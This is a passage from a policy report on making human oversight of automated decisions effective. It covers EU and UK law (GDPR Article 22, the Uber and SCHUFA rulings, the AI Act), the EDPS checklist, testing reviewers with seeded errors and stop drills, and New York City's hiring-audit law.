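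*Rotation* between types of task, which Naito also proposed, can include turns at doing the work without AI. However, staff then have to learn more than one job and may hand over cases halfway through. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend *separating roles*, so that nobody approves an output they stand to benefit from. For example, a sales manager shouldn't be the one to check whether the sales agent's emails are honest. But a full-time checker who never does the underlying work will lose the skill sooner, so an organisation that separates the roles also needs to rotate people through them. A very small organisation may have to bring in a reviewer from outside.

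Employers can also watch for decline by tracking how long reviews take and how often people disagree with the system. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that people will adjust to whatever the employer measures. A reviewer who knows that short reviews look bad can leave the file open for longer. It is safer to use these figures to prompt a break or more training than to judge someone's performance.

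### What an overseer's mandate should contain

Much of this can go into a written mandate, which an organisation should agree with an overseer before the job starts. Universiteit Leiden (2026) describes an analysis by the legal scholar Melanie Fink that groups the EU AI Act's requirements for effective oversight under authority, comprehension and working environment. The Joint Research Centre's interviews suggest adding purpose to these three, because people who don't know whether fairness or profit comes first will probably side with their employer. A mandate for a caseworker who reviews benefit cut-offs might read as follows.

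| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent wrongful cut-offs, even when this conflicts with a savings target |
| Power | Restore any payment at once, and hold a whole batch of cut-offs for a day |
| Who can overrule | Only the head of benefits, in writing and with reasons |
| When to override | Whenever there seems to be more than a one-in-ten chance that the cut-off is wrong |
| Time and information | At most 40 cases a day, with access to the full file and to the claimant |
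| Targets | None for cases closed or for agreement with the system |
| Protection | No penalty for a reasonable override that turns out to be mistaken |
| Skill | Training on the system's known faults, and one morning a fortnight deciding claims without it |
| Reporting | Suspected patterns go to the quality manager, who must reply within five working days |
| Handing back the role | The caseworker may step down in writing if the office doesn't provide any of the above |

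Each organisation should use the earlier calculation to set its own threshold for overriding the system, based on the harm that each kind of mistake does. If the organisation writes the threshold down, overseers will know that they don't need to be certain before they override, and they can cite it when a manager questions their decision.

Organisations will probably find the last entry the hardest to accept. It allows an overseer whose caseload doubles to 80 to return the job to the head of benefits, who must then restore the conditions, take personal responsibility for the decisions or suspend the system. Without it, the overseer still has their name on every decision and is close to becoming a moral crumple zone.

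## Meeting legal tests of human involvement

An organisation whose overseers lack real authority may also be breaking the law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to contest the decision, give their view and have a human intervene.

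Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A decision with real human involvement falls outside it, which gives organisations a reason to add a person to the process. If any involvement counted, a company could avoid the rule by paying someone to click "confirm", so courts have examined what the person contributed.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud after its software flagged them. Uber argued that two members of its risk team made each decision, under internal rules that required them to look at facts beyond the software's findings. According to Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers, a lower court had accepted that these reviews were genuine.

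The appeal court disagreed for three of the drivers. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* reports that Uber had not shown that the work of its team in Kraków was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had seen no examples or figures for cases that the team had decided on the basis of a conversation with the driver after a first warning. The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had held an interview before closing the account. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, concludes that whoever intervenes must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

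Uber therefore had to prove that its reviewers did something, and its internal rules did not prove this. The interview made it plausible that somebody had listened to the driver, but it was weak evidence of control because it did not show that the interviewer could recognise a false fraud signal.

The court also rejected Uber's claim that trade secrets justified withholding all information about how it had reached the decisions. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that Uber failed to comply and that in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

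### When a score is already a decision

A decision can also involve two companies, with the automated system in one and the human in the other. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

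The court required that there be a decision, that it be based solely on automated processing, and that it have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges held that "decision" was broad enough to include a credit score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. On the effects, they relied on the German court's finding that a bank almost always refuses the loan when the score is too low. They concluded that calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22 because the lender "draws strongly" on it.

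SCHUFA's argument that only the bank's refusal counted as a decision would have left a gap in the law. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it generally doesn't know how the agency produced it. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

The judges did not say how often a lender has to follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it. A deployer can easily count how often its staff agree with a system, but a high figure doesn't prove that they are rubber-stamping. Suppose a system recommends refusing 1,000 applicants and is wrong about 50 of them. A careful officer who overturns 40 of the 50 wrong refusals and mistakenly approves 10 other applicants will uphold 950 refusals. An officer who reads nothing and overturns one refusal in twenty at random will also uphold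 950, but will correct only two or three of the 50 errors.

### An explanation the customer can use

The CJEU's next major ruling on credit scoring concerned a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused a customer the contract because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that she had a good credit score, so the refusal made no sense to her. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", or adequate reasons for withholding it. A second court, which had to enforce that finding, asked the CJEU what the agency should have told her.

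The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the test as whether the person can understand which of their data the company used, and how, well enough to challenge the result. A counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the outcome, may be suitable. Handing over the algorithm fails the test because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible. Mondaq reports that if a credit agency gave the customer a different result from the one it produced, it must also explain the discrepancy. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

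### What the AI Act requires of developers and deployers

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, education and law enforcement. These duties apply even when a person makes the final decision. Article 14 covers what developers must build into these systems, and Article 26 covers what deployers must do when using them.

| What oversight needs | Developer (Article 14) | Deployer (Article 26) |
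|---|---|---|
| Understanding | A design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, interpret its output and detect anomalies | Overseers with the necessary competence and training |
| Resistance to automation bias | A design that helps overseers stay aware of it | Covered only by the general duty to train |
| Power over one output | A way to disregard, override or reverse it | Overseers with the necessary authority |
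| Power over the system | A stop button or similar procedure that halts it safely | Suspending use and reporting to the developer and the authorities when it may present a risk |
| Working conditions | Oversight measures for the deployer to put in place | The "necessary support" for overseers |

Deployers must also follow the developer's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 doesn't mention time or caseload, although "support" arguably includes them.

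This division of duties does not carry over to data protection law. Hennis (2026) notes in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that Uber built its own system and still owed its drivers meaningful human involvement. SCHUFA made no lending decisions but still fell under Article 22 of the GDPR. A deployer therefore can't assume that using a system built to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act also meets its obligations under the GDPR.

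The duties in the table were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products such as medical devices. The EU postponed them mainly because the technical standards for showing compliance weren't ready.

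Some systems may stay outside the duties for longer. According to Cooley, a model already on the market before the deadline can remain there without new obligations unless its design changes significantly. The firm also lists an August 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities. In the 2024 Act, that date applied to systems already on the market, so an authority buying a new one shouldn't assume it has until 2030.

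### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines why human oversight fails in practice and lists twelve mistaken assumptions. Two are about the technology: that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand over control when it meets an unusual case. Three are about overseers: that they know what to do, are able to do it and have appropriate intentions.

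The other seven concern how people and systems work together. Organisations wrongly assume that:

- automation doesn't influence human judgement;
- a decision isn't automated if a human supervises it;
- overseers have the authority to decide;
- people and machines do better together;
- overseers have adequate means to override the system;
- transparency and explainable AI improve oversight;
- oversight can make up for a system's defects.

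From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers formally had the power to override it, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

The EDPS argues that explanations mostly clarify routine decisions and may not reveal when an AI system is handling a case beyond its abilities, which is when oversight matters most. It cites an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which wrong recommendations with simple explanations made their choices less accurate. This fits the experiments on over-reliance described earlier. However, the EDPS also recommends that systems give a clear rationale and a confidence score, so it objects only to relying on explanations.

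The paper's most practical advice is that deployers should presume decisions are automated where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The paper disclaims any legal interpretation, but a ruling like SCHUFA is less likely to surprise a deployer that follows this advice.

### The checklist applied to a loan refusal

In May 2026 the EDPS turned this analysis into a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Its roughly 40 items are meant for EU institutions to assess themselves, but other organisations can use them too. The checklist allows lighter measures for lower risks. The EDPS warns that it is not a test of legal compliance.

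Suppose a bank's credit system recommends refusing 120 online loan applications a day. Two officers review 60 each between phone calls, with about two minutes for each application. They overturn 1% of the recommendations. Ten of the checklist's items would give these results:

| Checklist item | What the bank does | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The job description says officers may override | It does, though each override needs a written justification | Yes |
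| Officers can halt the whole system without reprisal | Only the head of credit can | No |
| Each shift has a maximum caseload | Officers must clear the queue by evening | No |
| Officers do nothing else while reviewing | They answer customers' calls | No |
| Training covers the system's limits and automation bias | Officers take a half-day course that covers both | Yes |
| Officers see plain-language reasons and a confidence score | Both appear with every recommendation | Yes |
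| A second person independently checks high-impact decisions | One officer decides | No |
| Appeals are easy to make and lead to improvements | Applicants can appeal online, but nobody analyses the results | Partly |
| The bank measures how many errors officers catch | It counts overrides but not errors | No |
| The bank plants anomalies and records how officers respond | It has never done so | No |

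The bank could fix three of these failures quickly by capping the caseload, moving the phone calls to other staff and letting officers halt the system. It would then meet six of the ten items without knowing whether its officers catch any errors.

The override count can at least set an upper limit, once the bank has had a sample of refusals checked independently. If overrides are *v* of all recommended refusals and *e* of those refusals are wrong, then:

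share of errors caught ≤ *v* ÷ *e*

Suppose the sample shows that 5% of the refusals are wrong. The officers overturn 1%, so even if every override is correct, they catch only one error in five. An override rate well below the error rate therefore proves that officers don't catch many of the errors. A high rate wouldn't prove that they catch many, because it could come from overturning refusals at random, as one officer did.

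In a dispute under Article 22, the training course and job description would probably not be enough to show human involvement. After the Uber ruling, the bank would want records of cases in which an officer looked beyond the score, spoke to the applicant and changed the result. The officers' agreement with the score in 99% of cases would make it harder for the bank to deny that it draws strongly on the score. Even if the bank lost that argument, the refusals could still be lawful if it showed that automated decisions were necessary for the contract. It would then have to offer each applicant human intervention and a chance to contest the refusal.

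### The position in the UK

The UK kept the EU's rule after Brexit and then loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can also make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

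The old rule allowed solely automated decisions only in the three situations listed in Article 22. The new one allows them more generally, provided that people have certain safeguards, as Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* explained before the bill became law. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards, which have applied since 5 February 2026, are the rights to information about the decision, to make representations, to obtain human intervention and to contest the result (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*).

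These safeguards do not apply once human involvement is meaningful, even if AI strongly influences the outcome. An organisation can therefore reduce applicants' rights under this law by adding a reviewer who meets the definition of meaningful involvement. Applicants may still be better off if the reviewer catches errors, but if the reviewer only looks diligent, applicants lose the right to contest the decision and get no benefit from the review.

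Huq argues that an older principle can fill part of this gap for public authorities. In the *Tameside* case, a minister ordered a council to go ahead with a school reorganisation because he doubted that it could select grammar school pupils in time without the teachers' cooperation. He had not found out whether the council could manage without them. The judges held that a decision-maker must take reasonable steps to get the information the decision requires. Under Huq's proposal, an official who relies heavily on an AI system would have to inquire into its suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case.

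That would require the benefits office to know something about the system's error rate before relying on it. But courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made, which gives officials a lot of discretion. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more essential information about its reliability becomes. The duty also doesn't apply to private companies such as the bank.

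In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which calls for a dedicated AI law and criticises developers' freedom to pass liability on to less powerful deployers. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes the committee's finding that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

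These recommendations are not law. The government was due to reply by 14 November, and Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained on 1 December that the government had not replied.

### Procedures or proof

Nearly all of these tests concern the conditions of oversight. They require competent people with authority, a suitable design, and some evidence that a review took place. The two loan officers could have good training, full authority and a quiet room, and still miss four errors in five. None of the laws described here expressly requires a deployer to show what share of a system's errors its overseers catch. The EDPS checklist includes that measurement, but the checklist is voluntary and sets no pass mark.

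Lawmakers have good reasons to prefer procedures. One is that the right answer often can't be known. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it can only ask other experts whether the refusal was reasonable.

Small deployers also have too few cases to measure how reliably their reviewers catch errors. A lender that refuses 40 people a month, 5% of them wrongly, makes about 24 errors a year. If its reviewer catches 12 of them, the true catch rate could be roughly 30% to 70%, a range too wide for a regulator to enforce a standard. A fixed pass mark would also encourage deployers to test their staff on easy errors. An inspector can, by contrast, check procedures before anyone is harmed. Procedural requirements also rule out the worst arrangements with little effort, such as those where overseers can't correct anything because they have no authority.

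The strongest reason to require a procedure is that these laws protect individuals. A driver whose case nobody read gets no benefit from a team that catches 80% of errors on average. People also have an interest in explaining their side to someone who can change the decision, whatever that reviewer's record of catching errors, and only a procedure can guarantee them that chance.

These are convincing arguments against a universal pass mark, but not against requiring large deployers to measure their oversight. The bank handles 120 refusals a day and could have officers who haven't seen the score decide a sample afresh. A law could require it to do this and keep the results for regulators and courts, without setting a pass mark. The AI Act might lead to this without amendment. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them, and a judge could treat a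 very low catch rate as evidence that they can't. But those duties don't start until December 2027, so it will be some time before courts interpret "effectively".

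## Testing human control before relying on it

A deployer that wants to know what share of a system's errors its overseers catch has to plant errors and count how many they catch, because training records don't show this. *TSA Is Taking Steps to Improve Expedited Screening Effectiveness* (Grover, 2016) reports that screeners at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens US air passengers, get at least 40 hours of classroom training and 60 hours on the job, and have to pass certification tests and a yearly review. In 2015, undercover testers still got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, ABC News reported. The testers' job was to beat the system, so an ordinary smuggler would probably succeed less often.

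Audits of procedures have the same weakness. In November 2025 the driverless taxi company Waymo announced that the certification firm TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance programme, in which staff help cars from a distance (quoted in CleanTechnica, 2025). A month later, a power cut in San Francisco produced more requests for help than the staff could answer promptly, and stalled cars blocked traffic. The audit may have been accurate about the procedures, but passing it didn't mean the programme could cope with a sudden surge in requests.

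Checklists for the EU's AI Act only partly test human control. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for employers, such as how they train overseers and whether the interface reduces automation bias. An employer could answer these well without knowing whether its overseers catch any errors. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes confirming that an operator can take control at any time. This tests whether the override works, but not whether people use it when they should.

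A test of the whole chain of human control starts with a realistic fault and ends when somebody has prevented the harm. Testing the stages separately isn't enough, because the handovers between them can fail too. Under EU aviation rules, for example, an authority must approve a sniffer dog and its handler separately and then as a team. For AI systems, seeded errors (known mistakes placed among real cases) and stop drills together cover most of the chain.

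### False bombs in real luggage

Airports have the most experience with seeded errors. In *threat image projection*, software adds the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it had added the threat. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to suggestions for keeping radar operators and factory inspectors efficient, which were already common by 1964.

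The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) requires screeners to log in individually and forbids giving them any hint that a false threat is coming. The threats must appear in varying positions, and the system must keep each person's results for at least a year.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Software had inserted them into the images of 2.9% of bags. The airport also sent people through with real prohibited items, and screeners found 79% of those. Screeners who caught more false threats were also more likely to find the real items, so the test measures something relevant. But screeners overall caught a larger share of the false threats than of the real items, so an airport should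 not expect a screener who scores 90% on the test to find 90% of real threats.

One reason is that many of the test images are too easy. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine 600 test images. In about one in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which raised the overall detection rate by about one percentage point. When the researchers left out the images of simple luggage, with few overlapping objects, detection fell by about ten points. Anyone preparing seeded errors should therefore focus more on making them hard enough than on removing small signs that they are fake.

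### Running the test in an office

Suppose the bank whose officers review 120 recommended loan refusals a day has hired more officers and moved the phone calls to other staff. It wants proof that the officers catch at least 80% of wrongful refusals.

The bank should start with the most harmful errors, which it can find in past complaints and appeals. It might choose mistyped incomes, debts that belong to someone with the same name, and irregular earnings that the system misreads. Someone outside the review team then writes applications that contain these errors, in the same format as real ones, and keeps a secret list of them. The software must prevent the planted applications from producing letters or entries on a credit file.

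Four planted errors a day would make up about 3% of the cases. The rate matters because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. If real errors occur in only one case in a thousand, testing at a 3% rate would make the officers look better at catching them than they are. Airports partly avoid this problem by projecting false threats all the time, so the higher rate becomes part of the normal job. A deployer can do the same, but the test result then applies only while it keeps planting errors.

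Scoring has to cover false alarms as well as catches. The bank can include refusals that two senior officers have independently confirmed, and count how many the reviewers overturn. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate a false alarm rate, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized bottles. A catch should count only if the correction would have taken effect in time. If an officer notices the wrong income but still approves the refusal, that should be scored as a miss.

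These tests should take place during ordinary shifts, because a test on a quiet training day would miss declines in performance that occur under a high workload. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners with a high workload began to detect fewer fake threats after ten minutes, and their detection then fell faster.

Afterwards, the bank should tell officers what they missed. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) describes an experiment in which explaining a biased algorithm helped more people recognise the bias but didn't improve their decisions on average, whereas feedback on past decisions improved both.

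### What 51 catches out of 60 establish

After 15 working days, the officers have seen 60 planted errors and caught 51, or 85%. Luck plays a large part in a sample this small. The 95% interval, the range of true catch rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 74% to 92%. The bank requires a rate of at least 80%, and the officers' true rate may well be lower, so the test hasn't established that they meet the requirement.

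To establish a required rate *r* with *n* planted errors, the observed rate must satisfy:

observed rate − *r* ≥ 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

With 60 errors and a required 80%, the margin is about 10 points, so the officers would have to catch 55. More cases shrink the margin:

| Planted errors | Caught (85%) | 95% interval | Working days at four a day | 80% established? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 51 | 74% to 92% | 15 | No |
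| 120 | 102 | 78% to 90% | 30 | No |
| 260 | 221 | 80.2% to 88.8% | 65 | Yes, barely |
| 600 | 510 | 82% to 88% | 150 | Yes |

Even with 260 cases, officers whose true rate is 85% would score below 85% about half the time, and would then probably fail. The bank would need about 470 cases to give them an 80% chance of passing. If they caught 90%, about 110 cases would be enough, so improving their work may be cheaper than continuing to test them.

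The average can also hide a weakness in one type of case. Suppose the officers caught all 20 mistyped incomes and 19 of the 20 mistaken identities, but only 12 of the 20 cases of irregular earnings. The bank should look into that third group without waiting for more data.

Judging individuals takes even more cases. At the airport, telling better screeners from worse ones took about 100 false threat images per screener, provided the images were hard enough. Buser and colleagues recommend using more when the score has consequences such as compulsory retraining, for which an average of 214 per screener were needed.

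### Stop drills

A stop drill tests whether people can halt the system and manage without it. Someone triggers a fault without warning the staff, and observers measure how long each part of the timing condition takes. The few people who know about the drill must include someone who can end it.

Suppose the benefits office runs a drill at 10:00 on an ordinary morning. The system starts cutting off benefits to large numbers of fictitious claimants, and the next payment run is at 12:30.

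| Stage | Time taken | What the observers record |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 40 minutes | The alert goes first to an engineer who is on leave |
| Decide | 90 minutes | The duty manager has authority to hold the cut-offs but thinks the head of benefits must agree |
| Act | 10 minutes | The duty manager's account can't open the pause control, so a colleague has to log in |
| Take effect | 30 minutes | Cut-offs already in the queue continue |

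On paper, the office had a named owner, a deadline and a working pause control, but in the drill it needed 170 minutes and had 150. The biggest delay came from a manager who didn't know how much authority they had, which is very easy to fix.

The system should then stay off for the rest of the day to test whether the office's ten caseworkers can decide 120 claims by hand. A fallback that works for one case may fail for hundreds. In the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars could treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and that the spike in requests created a backlog. The company had set up these confirmation checks early in its deployment, and after the power cut it began to revise them "to match our current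 scale".

Such a backlog can grow quickly. In a hypothetical case where staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 60 arrive each minute, 600 cars will be waiting after 15 minutes, and the last will wait half an hour. A drill with one car would give false reassurance because staff would answer its request promptly.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the failure seemed to lie in how Waymo managed its operations, and that the company should have suspended the service earlier. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also brought down mobile networks. Stanford CIS describes robotaxis blocking one another, which staff who deal with each car separately may struggle to resolve. A good drill should therefore include many simultaneous requests and cut off something the fallback relies on, such as mobile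 service. A company can send simulated requests to its real staff instead of stalling hundreds of real cars.

### Walter's proposal for mandatory tests

In February 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, the economist Johannes Walter proposed making tests of human oversight compulsory for every high-risk use. They would be part of the conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the law's requirements. The simplest tests would compare outcomes under human oversight with those the system would have produced alone. Green also demands proof, but Walter was writing about a specific law and could say where the tests belonged in it.

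Walter gave two answers to what should happen if oversight fails the test. The policy brief proposes limiting or prohibiting reliance on that oversight. A shorter article in The Parliament Magazine calls for randomised controlled trials and for keeping a system out of use if overseers can't prevent its biases. The second answer is safer, because removing an ineffective overseer makes sense only if the system is acceptable without one.

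The final Act doesn't include these tests. It requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this will be hard to enforce, partly because nobody can identify the right answer for many decisions. They suggest that the Act's technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) similarly objects that Article 14 demands a capability that regulators can't verify any better than clients can. Seeded errors would help with both problems, since whoever plants them knows the right answer and can show a regulator the results.

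A drawback of Walter's choice of the conformity assessment is that it mostly happens before a deployer uses the system. A developer can test whether trained people can catch errors with its interface, but not whether a particular bank's officers do so on a busy afternoon. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias has causes in the organisation and its people as well as in the design. A legal duty to test would therefore have to cover deployers too.

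### Objections

Mitchell and colleagues argue that thorough testing of AI agents is too expensive for most deployers, so people must supervise the agents while they run. Relying so heavily on supervisors is a reason to test them too. The bank's 260 planted errors would take about 108 hours over 13 weeks, assuming each takes 20 minutes to write and 5 to review. A lender with 40 refusals a month could plant only one or two errors among them, so it would have to share cases and results with similar lenders, perhaps through the vendor.

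The airport results suggest that planted cases overstate performance but can still show who needs help and whether a team is getting worse. A deployer can check how much its own test overstates performance by having outsiders occasionally submit realistic cases through the normal channel, as airports do with covert tests. It should treat a failed test as stronger evidence than a pass.

Overseers can learn to recognise a test, which is a serious problem when the people running it benefit from a good result. GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that screeners did better in checkpoint tests run by local airport staff than in the same tests run by headquarters. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said colleagues often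 recognised the test because officials always used the same bag. TSA's separate inspection team avoids this by testing several checkpoints at once and leaving after the first round, before word spreads. An organisation that deploys an AI system should likewise use outside testers and regularly replace the test cases it plants among real ones.

**Rare harms.** Deployers can only plant errors that someone has imagined, and an 80% catch rate would be far too low for the worst harms. To show that overseers catch even one known kind of error 99% of the time, a deployer would need about 300 planted examples without a single miss. Stop drills help a little, since staff can practise halting a system whatever the cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends auditing a sample of cases where overseers agreed with the system, which can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought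 to plant. For harms that are both rare and unacceptable, though, the deployer should rely on limits set beforehand, because no practical test could show that overseers are good enough.

### When to test again

Airport security practice is a rough guide to how often to test. TSA policy requires managers to check screeners' scores on false threats every month, and its covert tests ran in six-month cycles. Under the European rules, a dog team's approval lasts at most 12 months. The bank could plant errors continuously, review the results monthly and calculate a new catch rate each quarter. For most systems, two stop drills a year seem reasonable, one of them outside office hours.

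Some changes should immediately invalidate a test result. The staffing and workload thresholds below are judgements, and deployers with more at stake should set them lower.

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or new settings | The system makes different errors, or so few that overseers stop looking | Seeded errors, including new kinds |
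| A new display or explanation | People may check cases differently | Seeded errors |
| A quarter of the overseers are new | If newcomers catch 55% and the rest 85%, the average falls to about 78% | Seeded errors, and a drill if newcomers can stop the system |
| Cases per overseer rise by a fifth | Each case gets less time, and the fallback has more to carry | Both tests, at the new workload |
| The system gets new tools, data or users | It can do new kinds of harm, and people may have to stop it in more places | Both tests |

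Somebody also has to check that the tests are running and that faults get fixed. Grover reports that software problems led some US airports to switch off threat image projection for long periods, and that nearly 14% of airports submitted no results for 2013. In the 2019 report, GAO found that TSA inspectors had submitted nine vulnerabilities since 2015 to a new process for fixing them, and that the process had formally resolved none of them by September 2018. In some cases, officials took up to seven months to decide which office was responsible. Before running a test, a deployer should name the person who will fix any failures, and it should repeat the failed part once that person reports a fix.

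## Making transparency reports and audits count

A deployer that has tested its own overseers knows roughly how many errors they catch, but outsiders have only its word for this. Publishing the results helps if somebody reads the report, can check its accuracy, and can penalise the organisation for poor results, for example through a fine, a lawsuit, a lost contract or bad publicity. Busuioc and colleagues argue that disclosure is only the first stage of accountability. Without the later stages, an organisation could publish the same bad result every year.

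A report can have an effect even if few people read it. An organisation that expects even one competent reader with the power to punish it may fix a fault before publishing. But if it thinks nobody would notice a missing report, it may not publish one.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, post the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates each group's *impact ratio*, which is the share of that group the tool selects divided by the highest share selected from any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination,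 but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.75 still complies.

The law therefore relies on job seekers to avoid employers with bad results. *Null Compliance* (2024) tested whether applicants could find those results. In late 2023, 155 students spent up to half an hour on each employer's web pages, looking for audits and notices as an applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mostly from employers that hire graduates of one university, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

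Each employer largely decides for itself whether the law applies, so these figures don't show that the other employers broke it. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use identical software. The one that gives the score a weight of 40%, the interview 35% and the CV 25% needs an audit, but the one that gives the interview 40% and the score 35% doesn't. Outsiders can't see these weights and have no formal way to challenge the employer's decision. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

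The study calls it *null compliance* when an audit is missing and outsiders can't tell whether the employer broke the law. The employer may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may have an audit that it is keeping private. Some employers probably do hide audits. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it.

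An employer with a bad audit result has a financial reason not to post it. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If the city checks an employer one year in ten and catches one violation in 17, the expected fine for staying silent is about $3,200 a year. If posting a poor ratio adds a 5% chance of a discrimination case costing $2 million, posting costs $100,000 on average. For posting to be cheaper, the city would have to catch and fully fine about 18% of silent employers each year.

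DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". The city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The city relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Few applicants would know that an audit was missing, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has agreed to improve its enforcement, though DCI sells these audits and benefits from stricter enforcement.

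The law has had some effect. Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 public audit reports by November 2024, and one company told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. But a law like this would work much better if every large employer had to file a signed statement in a central register, saying whether it uses a hiring tool and, if it claims an exemption, why. Failing to file would then be a clear violation, and regulators could investigate any statement they suspected was false.

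### The EU's moderation database

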